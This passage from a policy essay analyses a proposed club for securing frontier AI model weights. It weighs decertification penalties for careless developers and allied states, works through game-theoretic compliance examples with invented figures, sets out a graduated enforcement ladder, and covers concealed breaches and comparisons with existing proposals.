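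A club could still share some security information with a firm it has decertified for carelessness. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, which describes the members' 2025 agreement, separates threats, such as attack methods and signs of intrusion, from flaws in models. A club could keep sending a decertified member information about threats, because the member needs it to repair its defences. It would have better reason to withhold information about unpatched flaws in other companies' models, which a careless recipient could leak. Since the Forum's *Progress Update* describes the agreement as voluntary, members could presumably adopt such a rule themselves.

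An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that falls below the baseline. But it would struggle to set a price because hardly any weight thefts are known. The policy would pay for the developer's own losses, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. Insurance probably matters more to a small hosting company than to a leading developer that can absorb a large loss.

### What an allied state could lose

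| Benefit | Who could withdraw it | What the state would do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Exporting governments, chiefly the United States | Buy weaker or Chinese chips, rent capacity abroad, or tolerate smuggling |
| Hosting of weights | The developer, or its government | Use the same models remotely |
| Early model access | The developer, often together with its government | Wait for general release |
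| Joint projects | The other partners | Work alone or find new partners |

Chips are probably the most valuable benefit because few countries have many of them. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips used for AI. Gomes also cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters, and China about 15 per cent.

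Withdrawing hosting is the penalty that best fits the offence. If a developer moves its weights out of a poorly guarded country and leaves no copy behind, the risk there ends, and the country's hospitals and ministries can still use the model over the internet. The state loses investment, legal control over the machines and the assurance that nobody abroad can switch the service off. These losses are much smaller than losing access to the model, so the threat is easier to carry out but also weaker.

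Early access would matter most to an ally's cyber-defence agency. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes American officials limiting such access to select groups of trusted partners.

Hardly any joint projects exist yet on the scale that would matter. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies to develop the most advanced models. A partner in such a project could lose its share in the next model. It would also learn techniques that nobody could take back, so the other partners would have to check its security before it joined.

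A state might want to meet the baseline but lack the legal power to enforce it on companies. *Guardrails for growth*, a November report by the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026), identifies gaps in British regulation, including the power to inspect models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous activity. Britain has one of the world's leading AI security institutes, so many other allies are probably worse prepared. A club would have to give such states time to pass laws before it could fairly penalise them.

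### What others have proposed

Several published proposals contain parts of such a club, but they mostly attach the penalty to something other than weak protection of weights.

In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress think tank proposes giving more secure chips easier access to foreign markets. In the countries most likely to divert chips, Burga would cut the Diffusion Rule's licence-free allowance from about 1,700 H100-equivalent chips a year per buyer to 200, but keep the higher limit for chips with a "High Security" certificate. To earn the certificate, a chip would need features that resist tampering and either let officials check its location or make it much less useful for forbidden work.

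The location check uses signal speed to estimate distance. A nearby trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which shows roughly how far away the chip can be. A smuggler could take the chip offline, but officials would notice the missing replies. Other features, such as an operating licence that the chip must keep renewing, may need years of research.

Burga's draft enforcement terms require an exporter to immediately report evidence that someone is defeating a certified chip's protections, and allow BIS to revoke the certificate if the chip no longer meets the requirements. However, the certificate covers a model of chip, not its buyer. Revocation would push the chipmaker to improve its design, but a data centre with poor physical security would lose no more than a careful one with the same chips. BIS has since repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, so the draft would also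 need a new legal basis.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would cover any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. Accredited private bodies would audit the developer's security and management, and public AI safety institutes would test the model. If the institutes judged the model's risk unacceptable, the state would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would set no separate penalty for failing the security audit. It would leave enforcement to each state and would need both the United States and China to take part.

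Scholefield and colleagues suggest private auditors for security, partly because security audits are less likely to require sensitive information than tests of a model's inner workings. That seems doubtful for audits of weight security, since a thief could use a good audit report to work out where to start. The November framework would instead place federal examiners permanently inside the leading companies, with full access to buildings and models, to check whether safeguards match each model's risk and protect it from theft and misuse.

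Those examiners would use a common scale of AI hazards, modelled on the US categories for nuclear facilities and the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Federal agencies would have six months to publish it. The framework's penalties appear in its part on military AI, where companies that knowingly conceal serious risks or misrepresent their systems' safety could face civil liability for the resulting harm. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* offers much better detection than most proposals, but it does not include decertification or any other step at which a company loses access to something.

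Two proposals for states come closest to a club. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would deny advanced chips to countries without certified regulation of frontier AI. Robert Trager and others proposed in 2023 that an international body certify countries, and that certified countries restrict trade in AI products with the rest. As with Nordhaus's climate tariffs, the threat of exclusion would grow as more countries joined. Scholefield and colleagues cite research finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms.

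| Proposal | Whom it judges | Who checks security | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional chip exports | A model of chip | BIS and other agencies, on the chipmaker's evidence | Certificate, and with it the higher export limit |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Developers | Accredited private auditors | A pause, if a model's risk is unacceptable |
| November framework | Developers | Resident federal examiners | Civil penalties, chiefly for concealment in military AI |
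| OpenAI's procurement gate | Developers | Third-party auditors | Federal sales |
| Secure Chips Agreement | States | An international agency | Advanced chips |
| Certification of countries | States | An international body | Trade in AI products with certified countries |

Some proposals would let a court make the final decision. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would require developers to report confidentially each quarter on how far AI has taken over their research, and to disclose important changes within four business days. Its last step is a court order to block or halt a model's development or use. The EU's experience with adequacy suggests that a court may be more willing than an agency to act against a member that everyone depends on.

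A wider agreement would have to include rivals. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. The second part, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that constraints on frontier development can be verified, reported and independently audited. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, likewise think that states could verify many agreements without speculative technical advances. However, counting chips or large training runs is easier than showing that nobody has copied a model's weights.

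### A developer that rents its computing

The values in this example are invented. Suppose a developer must spend a net $150 million a year to meet the baseline. Exclusion would cost it $400 million a year, made up of $280 million from more expensive and delayed computing, $100 million in lost government business and $20 million for everything else. Inspectors have a 40 per cent chance of detecting a failure in any year, and the club acts on a quarter of the failures they detect, so *q* is 0.1. The discount factor *d* is 0.8 because AI developers can't count on the distant future.

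The compliance condition from the theory then gives

*c* ≤ 0.8 × 0.1 × 400 / (1 − 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 114.

The threat of decertification makes it worthwhile to spend up to $114 million a year on precautions, so this developer is better off falling short of the standard. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Weak value | Highest *c* ($ million) | Strong value | Highest *c* ($ million) |
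|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly loss from exclusion | $100 million | 29 | $600 million | 171 |
| Chance of detection | 10% | 36 | 80% | 178 |
| Chance that the club acts | 5% | 30 | 100% | 246 |
| Discount factor | 0.6 | 52 | 0.9 | 189 |

The chance that the club acts changes the answer most because it is so uncertain. The developer complies if the club acts on at least three in eight of the failures it detects. A company can estimate its losses from its own accounts, but it can only guess whether its partners would go through with an exclusion, and it may well put that chance at zero. For the same percentage change, however, the loss moves the limit more than the chance of acting does.

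Exclusion may be a weaker threat to a developer with its own computing, such as Google, which designs its own AI chips and runs its own cloud. Such a company might lose only the $120 million from contracts and smaller benefits. The threat would then justify spending at most $96 million on precautions, even if the club detected and punished every failure immediately. To make the company spend $150 million, a government would need to add a legal duty with large fines.

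### An ally that hosts weights

The values here are invented too. Access to American chips, weights and projects is worth $500 million a year to an ally. Outside the club it could get $300 million a year from weaker chips, remote services and open-weight models, so exclusion costs it $200 million. Meeting the baseline costs $60 million. Inspectors detect a failure with 30 per cent probability, the club acts half the time, and *d* is 0.9, because governments expect alliances to last. That gives

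*c* ≤ 0.9 × 0.15 × 200 / (1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.15) ≈ 115.

The ally complies, with some room to spare.

| Input | Weak value | Highest *c* ($ million) | Strong value | Highest *c* ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside option | $450 million | 29 | $200 million | 172 |
| Chance of detection | 10% | 62 | 60% | 146 |
| Chance that the club acts | 10% | 43 | 100% | 146 |
| Discount factor | 0.7 | 52 | 0.95 | 148 |

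In the ally's case, the outside option matters most. The ally stops complying once its alternatives are worth more than about $396 million a year, even if the club hasn't changed. The ranges in both tables are guesses, and different ones could change the ranking. Still, the tables suggest that a club of companies should first make its threat believable, while a club of states should watch what its members could get elsewhere.

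### A ladder for weights

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States has no trusted, standard process for evaluating the security risks of frontier models and no proportionate remedies, so it resorts to blunt tools such as the June directive against Anthropic. A graduated set of responses to weight-security failures would give a certifier milder options to try before resorting to such tools.

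| Step | Typical trigger | For a company | For an allied state | Effect on weights already held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair plan | An inspector finds a missing precaution | Dated repairs and extra tests | The same at the data centre, with technical help | Protects them if the member does the work |
| No new weights or chips | A missed deadline or a failed staged theft | No new models from partners and no extra capacity | No new chip licences or shipments of weights | None |
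| Reduced access | A further missed deadline | Fewer machines may open partners' weights, with keys that last only days | Most use moves to machines in another country | Protects copies that need a key |
| Revocation | Refusal to repair, or concealment | No keys, shared projects or government contracts | No hosting, and existing chip licences end | Protects encrypted copies; others only if the member really deletes them |
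| Readmission | A fresh inspection and a staged theft that fails | New models, one at a time | One site at a time | Adds risk again, so it should start small |

Copied weights cannot be recalled, and the table shows how serious an objection this is. Stopping new shipments is the easiest penalty to impose, but it does not secure a model the member already has. Withholding keys can stop the member from opening encrypted weights again, unless someone has already extracted an unencrypted copy.

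Deletion is harder to trust because an inspector can watch a member wipe its servers but can't prove that no other copy exists. A renewable operating licence for chips, as in Burga's proposal, could stop a decertified data centre from running models on those chips, but it would not prevent a thief who had copied the model weights from using them on other chips.

Keys also don't protect weights that a developer trained itself, because no partner holds the keys to them. For those weights, the club depends on the repair plan or on a government with legal power over the developer. A club of rival developers can therefore protect the models its members share, but it can only give a member reasons to protect its own models.

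Repair plans have to be fast. A careless member with a 20 per cent yearly risk of losing its weights has about a 5 per cent chance of losing them during a 90-day plan. For a serious fault, the plan should start by moving the weights to a safer site or disconnecting the exposed machines within days. Other repairs can follow. This also makes the first step disruptive enough to deter, since the member can't run its business normally until it has fixed the fault. If a theft is in progress, the owner should stop issuing keys immediately, without going through the earlier steps.

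Readmission should depend on tests described to the member in advance. Canada regained most of its arms-export exemption in about two years partly because it knew what to fix. A readmitted member could receive one new model under short-lived keys, then receive the next after passing another staged-theft test.

### Members too important to exclude

A weight-security club would find it hardest to refuse the members it relies on most, which would be the company with the best model or the state with the most chips. FedRAMP had the same difficulty with Microsoft's GCC High. Just Security points out that the US government depends on Anthropic while being openly at odds with it.

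A certifier can start with a gradual cut-off, as browser makers did with Entrust. An agency can also keep a second supplier ready, which costs money every year but lowers the cost of switching. Somebody who doesn't use the product should make the final decision. None of this would help much if only one company had a model that the army considered essential.

The standard would be harder to apply to the leading state, the United States, which has about three-quarters of the computing power in AI clusters and probably holds most of the weights worth stealing. A club in which it inspects only its allies would not cover those weights. Allies have some leverage, because the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips and Taiwan makes most of those chips, but it's hard to imagine either stopping supplies over a badly guarded data centre in Texas. Resident federal examiners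 would be a more plausible way to protect weights in America, and allies could ask for summaries of the examiners' findings in return for accepting inspections at home.

### Freely available models

A member excluded from closed models can still download an open-weight one. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability. If that gap is typical, an excluded member would be left with models roughly half a year behind the best. The delay would hardly matter to an office that summarises documents, but it might matter a great deal to a cyber-defence agency, because its opponents could be using the newer models.

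Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves demand to options that nobody can monitor, such as foreign providers, smuggled chips and models on private machines. American prosecutors broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. Gomes expects less displacement where governments offer subsidised access through monitored clouds. This is a good reason to keep remote use available to an ally that has lost the right to host models. The ally would still have access that it could lose, and it would have less reason to build an uninspected private system.

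A country denied access to a model can use an open-weight one instead, but it still needs chips to run it. Small models run on ordinary computers, while serving a large one to millions of people requires a data centre. A threat to withhold chips therefore keeps more of its force than a threat to withhold a model, at least until other chip suppliers catch up.

The same short gap also reduces what a thief gains. If anyone can download a similar model seven months later, a stolen one gives a rival only a temporary lead, although seven months of secret hacking could do plenty of damage. A club should therefore apply its most expensive precautions to models that are clearly ahead of the open ones, and relax them when the open ones catch up. Members would then not have to spend heavily to guard something their competitors can get for free. The Diffusion Rule and the EU's code of practice both contained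 a version of this exemption.

### Members that hide breaches

A member that discovers a theft may be the only one who knows, apart from the thief. If reporting leads to exclusion, the member has a strong incentive to keep quiet. Permanent exclusion would cost the developer in the example above $400 million a year, or $2 billion in total at a discount factor of 0.8. If a hidden breach has a 10 per cent chance of coming to light, hiding it has an expected cost of $200 million. The developer will therefore report only if the penalty for reporting is less than $200 million, which is equivalent to about six months of exclusion.

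A club can raise the cost of hiding a breach or lower the cost of reporting one. Resident examiners would make a hidden breach more likely to be discovered, as would whistleblower protection, which the British committee also lists as a gap. If the chance of discovery were 50 per cent, hiding a breach would cost the developer an expected $1 billion. Civil penalties for concealment, which the November framework proposes for military AI, would raise that cost further, because a company cannot escape a fine by leaving the club.

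American aviation shows how to make self-reporting less risky. Since the 1970s, pilots who accidentally break a rule have been able to report it to a confidential system run by NASA. If they do so within ten days and meet a few other conditions, the aviation regulator does not suspend their licence or fine them, even if it finds out about the violation separately. Deliberate violations and crimes do not qualify. A weight-security club could similarly promise to require only a repair plan from members that promptly report a problem, and revoke certification if they conceal it.

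Such a promise must not excuse carelessness. The club should punish security lapses that its inspectors find, whether or not anything was stolen, and treat a reported theft mainly as a reason to inspect. It must also require good monitoring, because a company that never looks for breaches won't find any to report. The club can test that monitoring directly by staging a theft.

Information that developers share voluntarily with each other should be protected from use in decertification decisions. In a brief on information sharing and incident reporting, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage responsible sharing, including voluntary briefings to government. If a certifier could use a company's warning to its peers as evidence against the company, the company's lawyers would soon stop the warnings. The certifier should therefore rely on compulsory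 reports and its own tests, not on information shared through the Forum.

### A lever with other uses

The United States has paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine and removed Korean chip plants from a whitelist, so allies have good reason to fear that it would use a security standard to win unrelated disputes. Burga's draft rule would leave revocation to BIS's discretion, though it at least limits the grounds to failure to meet the security requirements.

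An exporting government that used decertification for purposes other than security would lose some of its own security, as the example of the ally shows. Suppose that, besides any security penalty, every member has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing access for political reasons. The threat of decertification then supports precautions costing up to $83 million instead of $115 million, because careful members can no longer fully protect their status. At a 30 per cent chance, the limit falls to about $53 million, and the ally stops meeting a baseline that costs $60 million.

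A published baseline, written reasons for each decision and a review panel with members from several countries would make misuse harder. The exporting government could still impose ordinary sanctions, but it would have to label them as sanctions. Washington probably would not accept these limits, since officials like export controls partly because they can decide case by case. Allies could ask for a smaller concession, such as a notice period during which existing chips and keys keep working unless there is evidence of theft.

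### Allies that build their own

A threatened ally might try to build a substitute, as South Korea did for Japanese hydrogen fluoride. How hard this would be depends on which models it wants to replace. Using somebody else's older model is becoming cheap. Gomes cites figures showing that the cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. But training a leading model still takes chips, power and expertise that few countries have, so an ally could need years to replace access to the best models.

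An ally that succeeds would have less reason to follow the club's rules, and would own a new set of weights that thieves might want. It might guard them well, since it would bear more of the loss from a theft. But the club would have one more site to worry about and less influence over it.

The best way to avoid this may be to give allies a share in something they would not want to leave. In a joint project like Belfield's, a partner would help choose the baseline and own part of the result. Scholefield and colleagues consider benefit-sharing and trade the most promising incentives for an international agreement. A partner with a share in a common model would also lose more through its own carelessness. In exchange, the United States would have to give up some control and depend more on a partner it might one day need to exclude.
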